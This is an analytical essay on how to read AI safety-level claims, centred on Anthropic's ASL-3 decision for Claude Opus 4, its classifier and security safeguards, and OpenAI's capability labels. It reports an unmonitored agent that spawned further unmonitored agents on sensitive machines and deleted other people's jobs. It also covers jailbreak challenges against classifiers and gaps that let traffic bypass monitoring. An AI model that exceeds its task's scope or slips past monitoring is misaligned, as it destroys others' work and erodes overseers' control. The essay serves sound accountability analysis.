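In the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic judged the model sufficiently far from the threshold but warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. Two models followed, and Anthropic ruled out that need for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4.

The most direct evidence for the Claude 4 models came from the bioweapon-planning trial, known as an uplift trial. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan. A control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, but every participant's plan had critical failures.

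Anthropic had decided in advance that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's result of 2.53 is below the 2.8 limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out ASL-3. That seems right, because with a control score of 25%, the limit corresponds to an average score of 70%, which is only 7 points above Opus 4's average, and the stated uncertainty was 13 points either way.

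The grading was uncertain too. Anthropic first reported an improvement of about 2.1 times for Sonnet 3.7, but the figure fell to 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. That drop is about twice the gap between Opus 4's result and the 2.8 limit.

The trial was also poorly suited to proving that the model had crossed the threshold, because five times the control score would have been 125%, which is impossible. Anthropic had an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which may correspond to the average score of 80% that it had set in advance as a sign of ASL-3 capabilities in the Sonnet 3.7 trials. Opus 4 fell short of that score.

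Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days questioning the models as an adversary might, a method known as red-teaming. They had no pass mark and reported on whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. For Opus 4, they noted substantially increased risk in parts of acquiring a bioweapon. For Sonnet 4, they saw some improvement but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

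| Evidence | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial (up to 2.8 acceptable) | About 2.1; later 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology tasks (below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in) | 69.7% on one task | 55% and 63.5% | 83% and 72% |
| Expert red-teaming | No capabilities that warrant ASL-3 | Some improvement, not enough to increase harm | Substantially increased risk in some areas |
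| Anthropic's conclusion | Sufficiently far below | ASL-3 not required | Neither ruled out nor found to have crossed |

Anthropic did not apply its limits for the virology scores mechanically. Opus 4 scored above the rule-in mark on one task, but the company did not conclude that it had crossed the threshold. Sonnet 4 scored in the inconclusive middle zone on both tasks, but Anthropic still ruled out that it had crossed the threshold. The company noted that Sonnet 4 was below the rule-in mark, but the model was not below the rule-out mark. The other evidence for Sonnet 4 was more reassuring, although the uplift trial used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model.

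On another test, Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of the 27 that Anthropic had set as its limit. All three models, including the two that Anthropic ruled out, beat human experts on a test of virology questions with images, so that test could no longer separate models that needed ASL-3 from those that didn't.

### What precautionary activation tells a reader

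Anthropic put Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard partly because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It had also decided, after launching Sonnet 3.7, to apply the stronger protections to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before it needed them and to get practice running them. Anthropic noted in its launch announcement that its policy lets it apply a higher standard without being sure that a model needs it.

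The activation alone is therefore weak evidence about what Opus 4 can do. Anthropic might have activated ASL-3 even if the model had tested well below the threshold. Its statement that it could not rule out the risk is much better evidence. Jared Kaplan went a little further, telling Perrigo that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that Anthropic's modeling suggested "this might be possible".

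### Whether Anthropic ever settled the question

Anthropic appears never to have published an answer on whether Opus 4 really needed ASL-3.

Anthropic's later testing moved on to the next threshold. For Claude Opus 4.1, an updated version of the model, Anthropic listed tests to rule out ASL-4 first, followed by "additional ASL-3 automated evaluations". In a later system card, it listed its virology uplift trial and expert red-teaming under ASL-4. Under its policy, once a model has ASL-3 protections, Anthropic needs to show only that the model doesn't require stronger ones. Proof about whether Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3 would have affected its required safeguards only if it showed that the model hadn't, which would have allowed Anthropic to relax them.

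In February 2026 Anthropic described the problem as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But these tests don't establish that the risk is high, because answering questions well is different from helping someone succeed in a laboratory. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

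Because of the delay, trials can show that current models have crossed a threshold, but can rarely show that they haven't. If an old model gives dangerous help, a more capable successor probably does too, but a safe result for the old model is weak evidence that its successor is safe.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. It also acknowledged that uncertainty justified protecting its own models but was a weak argument for asking others to do the same. Anthropic later said that it "treats" Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which similarly commits it to a precaution without claiming proof.

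### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" models

OpenAI's terms can also leave it unclear whether anyone has established that a model has a dangerous capability. Its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy, ranks such capabilities as "High" or "Critical" and requires safeguards for each. These names refer to capabilities, so they avoid the double meaning of "ASL-3".

In July 2025 OpenAI decided to "treat" ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. The threshold for High was the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. It used almost the same wording for the reasoning model in GPT-5. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who couldn't "say for sure" that ChatGPT agent had the ability, but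 thought it would have been deeply irresponsible to release it without comprehensive safeguards.

A developer may label a model "High" even if it is not much more capable than earlier models. According to AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of OpenAI's safety tests, the agent performed similarly to earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had released without treating it as High. Readers who compared only the labels would infer a larger difference than the tests showed.

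In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. One way to meet that threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI responded to this uncertainty by immediately tightening its security and pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

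Less than four weeks later, OpenAI concluded that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls Astra OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical threshold.

Cyber capabilities are easier to establish than biological ones because researchers can watch a model break into a test system. Nobody can responsibly ask novices to build a bioweapon and see how many succeed, so biologists have to rely on written plans, exam questions and harmless laboratory work. This probably explains much of why OpenAI could settle in weeks whether Astra had crossed the threshold, while the same question remained open for Anthropic's Opus 4.

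### What a reader may conclude from each finding

If a developer has **ruled out** a crossing, a reader may conclude that it judged the model unlikely to reach the threshold, given the tests and methods available at the time. The model need not have done poorly on every test, as Sonnet 4's scores show. The finding can also become outdated, so version 2.2 requires a new assessment after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods, even if the underlying model is the same.

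If a developer has **not ruled out** a crossing, it lacks a good enough argument that the model is safe under the lower standard. The model might be far below the threshold but hard to test, just short of it, or past it, so the chance of a crossing isn't necessarily 50%. A reader can narrow this down by checking the scores and whether the developer ran any tests that could have proved a crossing. For Opus 4, the evidence supports serious concern, but every participant's plan had critical failures, which is a reason to doubt that the model crossed the threshold.

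If a developer has established that a model crossed the capability threshold, someone with the right tools and access can get that capability from it, though ordinary customers may get much less. OpenAI's published test results for Astra reflect the access it gives to approved cybersecurity users, and the default version has tighter limits.

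## Checking which protections are in force and where they fall short

A model's hazard determines which safeguards it should have, but it may not have them all. The safeguards in force can also vary with how the model is accessed and from month to month. To check for a safeguard gap (a shortfall between the protections a model's capabilities call for and those in force), a reader needs to know what the named standard requires, and where and when the safeguards were running.

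### What the deployment half of ASL-3 promises

Under the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, Anthropic must show that its safeguards can withstand persistent attempts to misuse a dangerous capability. Version 2.2 of the policy, which Anthropic reprinted in its activation report for Claude Opus 4, gives seven criteria. The company must map the likely ways of misusing the model, layer several defenses to catch misuse that gets past any one of them, and have testers attack those defenses. It must fix breaches promptly and decide in advance what evidence would show that the safeguards are working. If it gives trusted users a version with fewer safeguards, it must use other controls that provide equal assurance. It must also document how models running on a partner's computers meet the standard.

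The criteria describe results and leave the choice of tools to the company. Anthropic's main tool for Opus 4 was a set of Constitutional Classifiers, which block a narrow range of harmful information. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses into prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable. It then generated artificial examples of each and fine-tuned the classifiers on them. Slower and more powerful monitors check traffic afterwards, too late to stop an answer, but they can reveal that someone has found a jailbreak. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks and hires firms to look for them on forums and black markets.

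Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that the requirement that safeguards be "robust" has several reasonable interpretations. The company chose a fairly modest, qualitative one, under which it must identify the most likely paths to a CBRN weapon and put significant obstacles in them. It rejected readings that would require it to block every path or to be 100% effective. It argued, correctly, that nobody has the real-world statistics to set a sensible numerical target. As a result, no published figure separates a deployment that meets the standard from one that doesn't.

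A public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier set of classifiers gives the best indication of what "significant obstacles" means in practice. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight, and each of them needed at least an estimated 33 hours. Their successful attempts tended to produce less detailed answers than an unguarded model would give.

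These figures are better evidence for the method than for the system that customers used. Anthropic noted that the classifiers it deployed with Opus 4 were smaller than the ones in the challenge and were set to block fewer legitimate requests, so they might be easier to beat. The deployed classifiers also covered a different subject, since at launch they dealt only with biological weapons.

Anthropic later described the deployment measures for Opus 4 as "narrowly focused" on certain tasks related to CBRN weapons. Even for biological weapons, the company concentrated on one kind of attacker, a non-expert who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. The measures give less protection against attackers who need only a little guidance, or who take a route to a weapon that the company didn't study. Anthropic considers both cases less likely but admits that it is unsure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who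 writes a newsletter on AI, disputes this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August 2026 Risk Report, arguing that one exchange could matter a great deal to someone held up by a single obstacle. The two sides disagree about how weapons projects fail, and neither has much public evidence.

### What the security half promises

The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy lists which attackers this includes. The standard covers activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, the company's ordinary employees, and state hacking programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programs that target Anthropic specifically. It also excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to devise new attacks using unknown software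 flaws.

Anthropic excludes these groups because the model should not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That is plausible for the threshold behind Opus 4's protections, which concerns help for people with an undergraduate science degree. A government with its own weapons laboratories gains little from such help. The argument weakens as models improve, since a more capable model might help those laboratories too. Which attackers a company can reasonably exclude therefore depends on the hazard, so a reader needs the capability findings to judge the security protections.

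Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. One of the less familiar ones limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the model's weights. Because a large model's weights take up so much storage, copying them out under this limit would take a long time, which gives the security team a chance to notice. Anthropic called the first version of this control preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time.

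Outsiders can check much less of the security against weight theft than of the deployment safeguards. Anyone with an account can test whether a classifier blocks a request, but testing whether someone could steal the weights requires inside access. The company cites outside audits of its early ASL-3 design and security certifications such as ISO 27001. These are useful evidence of sound general practice, but they don't establish whether the specific attackers on the list would fail.

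### The insider exclusion of May 14, 2025

Eight days before Anthropic activated the ASL-3 Standard, it stopped requiring the standard's security half to withstand "sophisticated" and state-compromised insiders. A footnote defines a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. The standard therefore doesn't have to protect against a junior engineer who can request access for an afternoon. It still covers "basic" insiders, who would include an expert hacker in the accounts department without such access.

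Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected soon after the launch that this might greatly reduce the required security. Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes weights or how many employees could get access to one, and at an AI company that could be a large share of employees.

Anthropic gives two more reasons in the policy's changelog, besides its argument that a jailbreak is more likely than a theft to give many people access to an unguarded model. Only a "relatively small number" of employees might be able to steal the weights, so they don't change the risk much. The AI research threshold also called for ASL-3 security, but there the company was worried about AI systems sabotaging its work from the inside, which generally doesn't require theft.

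The claim about a small number of employees depends on the figure Greenblatt asked about, which the changelog doesn't give. Readers' estimates range from 50 to 100 people on a narrow reading of the policy to 2,000 or 3,000 on a broad one. The change is modest if the narrow figure is right, but if the broad one is right, Anthropic removed much of its workforce from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand.

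The point about jailbreaks is stronger. It shows that theft by an employee is the less likely route, but not that the standard should stop covering it. Stolen weights are also worse in one respect, because a company can't recall them the way it can patch a jailbreak.

The change lowered what Anthropic had promised, but not necessarily what it did. Its activation report says that employees who want access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and that their access expires automatically. This rule applies to the people the revised standard leaves out. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic had some defense against them, but can no longer infer this from the term "ASL-3 security".

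### Protections depend on the route of access

Only some safeguards are part of the model itself, though people often call a model "protected" as if all of them were. Refusal training is part of the weights, so it goes wherever the model goes. Classifiers, monitoring and vetting are separate systems that a developer has to connect to each route people use to reach the model. The same weights can therefore be well guarded on one route and poorly guarded on another at the same time.

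Sometimes the developer intends the difference. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 more safeguards than Claude Mythos 5, although the underlying model is the same. The ASL-3 Standard also permits differences. Since October 2024, it has required the most demanding tests for systems open to the public, but accepted a combination of access controls and monitoring for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users.

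| Route to the model | Protections Anthropic describes | What a reader should check |
|---|---|---|
| Public app and API | Real-time classifiers, later monitoring, rewards for reported jailbreaks | Which hazards the classifiers cover |
| A cloud partner's computers | The same classifiers; monitoring with some technical differences | Whether the differences leave anything unmonitored |
| Vetted customers with exemptions | Manual vetting and continued monitoring in place of some classifiers | How many there are and who vets them |
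| The company's own staff | Access controls and monitoring | How much internal use the monitoring covers |
| Outside contractors | See the case below | Whether anyone has included this route at all |
| Possession of stolen weights | Only the refusals trained into the model | Whether the security standard covers the likely thieves |

An exemption is a safeguard gap only if the replacement controls are missing or weak. A biologist at a known institution who has passed a manual check, and whose use the company monitors, may pose less risk than an anonymous customer whose requests pass through a classifier. Whether each access route is adequately protected therefore depends on all of its controls together.

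### Eleven months without classifiers on contractor traffic

AI companies pay large numbers of people to talk with their models and rate the answers, and use the results for training and testing. At Anthropic, they do this on what it calls human feedback platforms. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that its blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not run on any of the traffic from these platforms from May 2025, when it first deployed models with the ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations with a model, rather than only rate answers from a fixed set.

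The cause was an internal-use setting that Anthropic had applied to traffic from outside the company. The setting turned off the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached the reviewers. The ASL-3 Standard calls for several layers of defense so that a failure in one doesn't expose the model, but this one setting disabled two of them.

Vetting might have made up for the lack of classifiers and monitoring on this route, as it does for exempt customers, but outside vendors had hired and checked the contractors. Many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable attackers the ASL-3 protections are meant for.

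After discovering the problem, Anthropic used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people had sent during the period for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same infrastructure, and 378 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 safety-testing transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

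Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This reflects its general view that a would-be attacker needs long, repeated help, so the conclusion is somewhat less reassuring to anyone who doubts that view. The review also depended on Sonnet 5's ability to recognize concerning conversations, since people read only 92 transcripts out of a vast number. Still, the company searched the entire period instead of a sample, and its finding of little or no harm is probably right.

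The finding about Anthropic's own processes is more worrying. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz thinks this is the right concern, because the company's mistakes tend to last a long time and apply on a large scale. He added that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had gone around them. The hours that skilled testers spent in Anthropic's public challenge measure how hard it is to get through a working classifier, so they don't apply to a route where the classifier is off.

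Anthropic also disclosed a smaller failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable. This access was possible for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. According to The Next Web, nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

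Anthropic then corrected its published risk rating. In the February 2026 Risk Report, which came out while the classifiers were still off for contractors, Anthropic had rated the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It now assesses the risk its models posed in February as low, because the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic made the correction because it had been wrong about the protections, not because the models' abilities had changed.

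### Would two labels have exposed the gap?

Separate labels for hazard and safeguards almost certainly wouldn't have revealed this gap sooner on their own. Anthropic believed its ASL-3 protections were on, so it would have labeled its safeguards "ASL-3" in good faith.

The February report is close to a test of this. Its table of models has a column for deployment safeguards alone, and that column's ASL-3 entries were still wrong for the contractor platforms.

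Checking each route to the model would have been much more likely to catch the problem. Someone would list every way of reaching the model and then confirm, on live traffic, that the safeguards respond. For a classifier, this can be as simple as sending a harmless test message that it should block, then checking that the message was blocked and logged. Such a test would have failed on the contractor platforms in May 2025.

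Even this works only if the list is complete, and Anthropic had left the feedback platforms out of its assessment. A list of products would probably omit them again because they aren't sold. It seems safer to start from the computers that run the model and find everything that sends them requests.

Separate labels help here in a more limited way, by making a false claim easier to recognize. "Opus 4 is an ASL-3 model" stayed true throughout the eleven months if the speaker meant the protections the model required, but "Everyone who uses Opus 4 does so behind ASL-3 classifiers" was false from the first day. During that period the public reached Opus 4 through ASL-3 protections and contractors didn't, so the model belonged in two cells of the earlier six-cell table at once. A statement has to name the access route to describe both cases.

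The date a report covers matters for the same reason. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic writes each Risk Report as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. The August report describes the company's models and safeguards on July 15, so someone reading it in December learns what protections were in force almost five months earlier. The policy requires each report to discuss noteworthy cases in which protections departed from the previous report's description, so the newest report is the best place to check whether an older one was right.

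### One set of protections for two weapons thresholds

Safeguards can also fall short when they all work as intended, if the model has become too capable for them. This could happen under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic's plans for both weapons thresholds build on its ASL-3 protections, while its recommendations for the industry are much stricter at the higher threshold.

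| | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Novel chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the model would help | People with basic technical backgrounds | Well-resourced teams, for example with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs |
| Anthropic's own plan | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
| Industry recommendation on misuse | Safeguards that are hard to get around reliably and for long | Safeguards that even well-resourced, well-staffed attackers are unlikely to get around reliably |
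| Industry recommendation on theft | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Security roughly at RAND SL4 |
| Whether Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation | It expects to, without guaranteeing it | Not stated |

"At least as strong as ASL-3" sets a minimum. If a future model crossed the higher threshold, Anthropic could meet that part of its plan by extending its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of request. Anthropic could still fall well short of what it recommends for the industry, because the recommendation calls for defenses against well-resourced attackers, and the ASL-3 Security Standard does not cover defense against state hackers who target the company.

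Anthropic openly distinguishes its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally, because a developer that paused while others continued might leave the world less safe. Even if this argument is right about what a company should promise, it doesn't make the lower level of protection sufficient for the higher hazard.

For now, this gap matters mostly for future models, because Anthropic judges that its current models don't meet the novel-weapons threshold. Its doubts about Mythos 5 suggest that the margin may be small, so that judgment is worth rechecking with each new model.

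Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's security is already inadequate. The August report describes Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally and which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. He argues that its theft would be extremely bad and objects that the company still takes only ASL-3 precautions, with nation-state attackers out of scope. Because no customer can use Model 2, it needs little protection against jailbreaks by the public, but its weights are as worth stealing as any other model's. The security half of the standard therefore matters far more for Model 2 than the deployment half, and someone who says only "ASL-3" leaves it unclear which half they mean.

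A reader can look for this kind of gap by finding the threshold the developer says a model has crossed, or cannot rule out, and then reading the matching recommendation. Anthropic's policy makes this easier by requiring each Risk Report to discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the thresholds in the industry table and, where relevant, whether it meets the corresponding standard of protection.

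### When low risk does not come from safeguards

Like the label, a developer's overall risk rating can obscure both the model's hazard and its safeguards. Risk may be low because the model can't do much harm or because it has good safeguards, and the two cases look identical in a summary table.

Outside reviewers looked at this for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The ASL-3 Standard barely addresses this hazard, since its deployment measures guard against misuse by users and its security measures against theft of the model. In the August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. It cited incidents in cybersecurity evaluations and its increased uncertainty, but said its arguments probably still supported "very low".

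METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20, 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

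The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and had no wider access to the company. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their text but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked it. Their judgment about monitoring deserves particular weight because it rests on material that other readers can't see.

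If their explanation is right, the low rating will not last long, because it depends on weak capabilities, and capabilities improve with nearly every release. A rating that depends on strong safeguards can remain valid for a more capable model, provided the safeguards keep up. A reader should therefore ask whether any "low risk" finding would still hold if the next model were considerably better.

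The August report contains an example of the monitoring problem in which, as in the contractor case, one route bypassed existing safeguards. Mowshowitz recounts that an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task. The agent launched further agents, also unmonitored, on computers with access to very sensitive resources. Anthropic noticed because the agents deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. Its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of those computers, though the company says it is working on this.

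METR's second review, published in November, had much better access, including extensive data that Anthropic doesn't make public. It covered the danger that automated research speeds up AI development beyond anyone's control. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic held that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its pace.

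That disagreement affects the safeguards because Anthropic plans to have completed ambitious security projects to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers by the time its models reach this threshold. It also plans to be keeping and analyzing logs of all its critical AI development by then. Mowshowitz reads the August report as showing marginal progress, with much left to do. If METR's suspicion is correct, a safeguard gap may already exist, and Anthropic's own classification wouldn't reveal it because it would understate the hazard.

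### When a model has more protection than it needs

A model can also have stronger protections than it needs. Before Opus 4 launched, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its new classifiers while they were protecting Claude Sonnet 3.7, which needed only ASL-2. This was a sensible way to find faults early.

Unneeded protection is rarely a safety problem in itself, but classifiers sometimes block legitimate work, especially in biology, and running them takes extra computing power. Anthropic said it had cut the number of wrongly blocked requests and expected the rest to affect only a narrow range of traffic.

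A classifier that interferes more with legitimate research will also lead more customers to ask for exemptions, and vetting and monitoring have to replace the classifier wherever an exemption is granted. Beyond some point, making the public filter stricter may leave more people outside it. This is a reason to match protections to the hazard, and to count the exemptions when judging how strict a filter is.

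Developers also add safeguards that a standard does not require. Fable 5 has restrictions on cybersecurity tasks, which the ASL-3 deployment measures did not cover, so calling it "ASL-3" would understate its protections against misuse for those tasks. The label could also overstate how well protected the model is if it gained abilities that call for defenses against state hackers. Because a model can have more protection than it needs against one hazard and too little against another, the comparison has to be made for each hazard as well as each route.

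## Testing a claim that a developer kept its commitments

A developer that publishes a safety policy will sooner or later announce that it followed the policy, and someone will dispute it. When the commitment turns on a phrase like "ASL-3 model", the two sides may simply be reading the phrase differently. An outsider can test the claim in four steps:

1. Quote the commitment in full, with any parenthesis or footnote that explains its terms.
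2. Find the version of the policy in force on the relevant date, and check that it still contains the commitment.
3. Pick out the words that trigger the commitment and the words for what the developer must then do.
4. Compare the facts with those words under each reasonable reading.

The ambiguity matters only if different readings of the safety level give different answers about whether the developer kept its commitment. In that case, a fair verdict has to name the reading it relies on, which is the step people most often skip. A developer can't break a commitment it has already withdrawn, although withdrawing it may deserve criticism.

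### The promise to define ASL-4

One such dispute began on May 22, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Garrison Lovely accused the company of breaking a 2023 promise by releasing a model it was treating as ASL-3 before it had defined ASL-4.

Anthropic made that promise in four places in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in different words each time.

| Place in version 1.0 | Deadline | What Anthropic would define |
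|---|---|---|
| Introduction to the framework | By the time "we reach ASL-3" | ASL-4 |
| List of initial commitments | Before first training "ASL-3 models" | ASL-4 evaluations |
| Table of levels | Before training ASL-3 models | ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign evaluations |
| ASL-3 containment measures | Before first training "ASL-3 models" | ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign evaluation protocols |

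Lovely quoted the first wording, which is the vaguest. Anthropic explained in a footnote that "ASL-N" primarily meant a set of safety measures, so "define ASL-4" could even mean writing the ASL-4 safeguards. The later wordings are clearer that the company had committed to describing the dangerous capabilities and producing tests to give early warning of them.

Two of the four also explain the deadline, in a parenthesis beginning with "i.e.", as "before continuing training beyond when ASL-3 evaluations are triggered". Anthropic thus chose the warning-sign reading for this promise. The "i.e." implies that triggering the tests is the same as being an ASL-3 model, but the company had designed the tests to trigger slightly below the level of ability it was worried about. The parenthesis should take precedence because it is more specific and fits Anthropic's stated purpose of having guardrails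 ready for its next model at all times.

### Whether Opus 4 met the trigger

By October 2024, Anthropic had rewritten the commitment. Under version 2.0, it would publish the capability thresholds for ASL-4 safeguards, and it would assess any model that "passes" the thresholds for ASL-3 safeguards against them before deploying it. Read literally, that covers only a model that has crossed a threshold. But version 2.0 also required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if the company couldn't show otherwise, and to make the follow-up assessment in that case too.

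In version 2.1, Anthropic tied the duty to the safeguards instead, saying it would update its list of thresholds and assess the model against them "in parallel with upgrading a model to the Required Safeguards". Anthropic describes version 2.2, which was in force when Opus 4 launched, as a minor revision that amended a footnote about insiders.

The table applies the four readings of "ASL-3 model" to Opus 4. The last row gives what Anthropic had committed to do once a model met the trigger.

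| Reading | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Versions 2.1 and 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model crossed the threshold | Not established | Not established; this is the literal trigger | Not established |
| Anthropic could not rule out a crossing | Met | Met; the policy treats this as a crossing | Met; this requires the upgrade |
| ASL-3 protections are in force | Met at launch, too late for a promise about training | Met at launch | Met at launch; the upgrade is the literal trigger |
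| A warning-sign test triggered | Probably met; this is the literal trigger | Probably met, but no longer the trigger | Probably met, but no longer the trigger |
| What Anthropic owed | ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign evaluations, before further training | Published ASL-4 thresholds and an assessment, before deployment | An updated list of thresholds and an assessment, alongside the upgrade |

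The warning-sign entries are marked "probably" because Anthropic had replaced its 2023 tests by the time it assessed Opus 4. The model scored above the threshold for ASL-3 capabilities on one of the newer virology tasks, so it probably would have triggered the 2023 tests, which were meant to trigger early.

Opus 4 therefore met the trigger under every version of the rules. It would have fallen short only if the rules required proof that the model had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic never made proof a condition. Whether Opus 4 was "really" an ASL-3 model has little bearing on whether the company kept its commitment.

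### What would have counted as defining ASL-4

Anthropic replied to Lovely twice, both times about the other half of the commitment. In the first reply, a spokesperson said that the levels now mapped to safety measures, called the 2023 text outdated, and pointed to the October 2024 revision. In the second, Anthropic said that its policy did define ASL-4 capability thresholds.

The second reply is correct. In version 2.1, seven weeks before the launch, Anthropic added CBRN-4, the threshold for helping state weapons programs. A model reaches it if, for example, it lets a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards for both deployment and security. It also added AI R&D-5, the threshold for dramatically accelerating AI progress. A model that reached AI R&D-5 would require at least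 ASL-4 security.

Anthropic had left the ASL-4 safeguards largely unwritten and said it planned to describe them in a future update. Critics could fairly call that a gap in its preparations, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic broke its promise, because the fuller 2023 wordings of that promise mention capabilities and evaluations but not safeguards.

Lovely's best point in reply was that the policy had high-level thresholds but lacked the detailed warning-sign evaluations Anthropic had promised to go with them. The policy's text supports this. Anthropic did test Opus 4 before release and announced that it had ruled out a need for the ASL-4 Standard, but in 2023 it had promised to define the tests before training went past the ASL-3 warning point. Defining tests in advance lets everyone know which results would be alarming and leaves the company less room to decide that afterwards.

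Judged by the 2023 text, Anthropic delivered the capability definitions but not the published evaluation protocols. The definitions may also have been late, because we can't tell from the launch date how far Opus 4's training had gone by March 31, 2025.

### How the promise ended

Version 1.0 stopped governing Anthropic's decisions on October 15, 2024, seven months before the launch. By then, Anthropic had also largely dropped its promise of warning-sign evaluations. In version 2.0, the company promised ASL-4 thresholds and replaced tests fixed in advance with an overall argument about each model.

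In the changelog for version 2.1, Anthropic explicitly said that it had "decided not to maintain" its commitment to define evaluations for the next level by the time it developed models at the current one. It considered the commitment needlessly complex because dangerous capabilities don't emerge in neat levels. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

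That is a good reason to stop counting in levels, but not to drop the early tests. Anthropic could have committed to publishing warning-sign tests for CBRN-4 without grouping it with anything else. Its changelog for version 2.0 gives a better reason not to fix tests in advance, which is that the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each one. Experience partly supports this, since models soon outgrew several of the biology tests. But outsiders lost a fixed standard for judging the next model.

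Version 2.1 kept a related protection. Before training or deploying any model that reached a threshold, Anthropic would describe the safeguards that threshold required. The company therefore had to describe ASL-4 safeguards before it had a CBRN-4 model, rather than before it had an ASL-3 model. It would still describe the safeguards before a model needed them, but with less advance notice.

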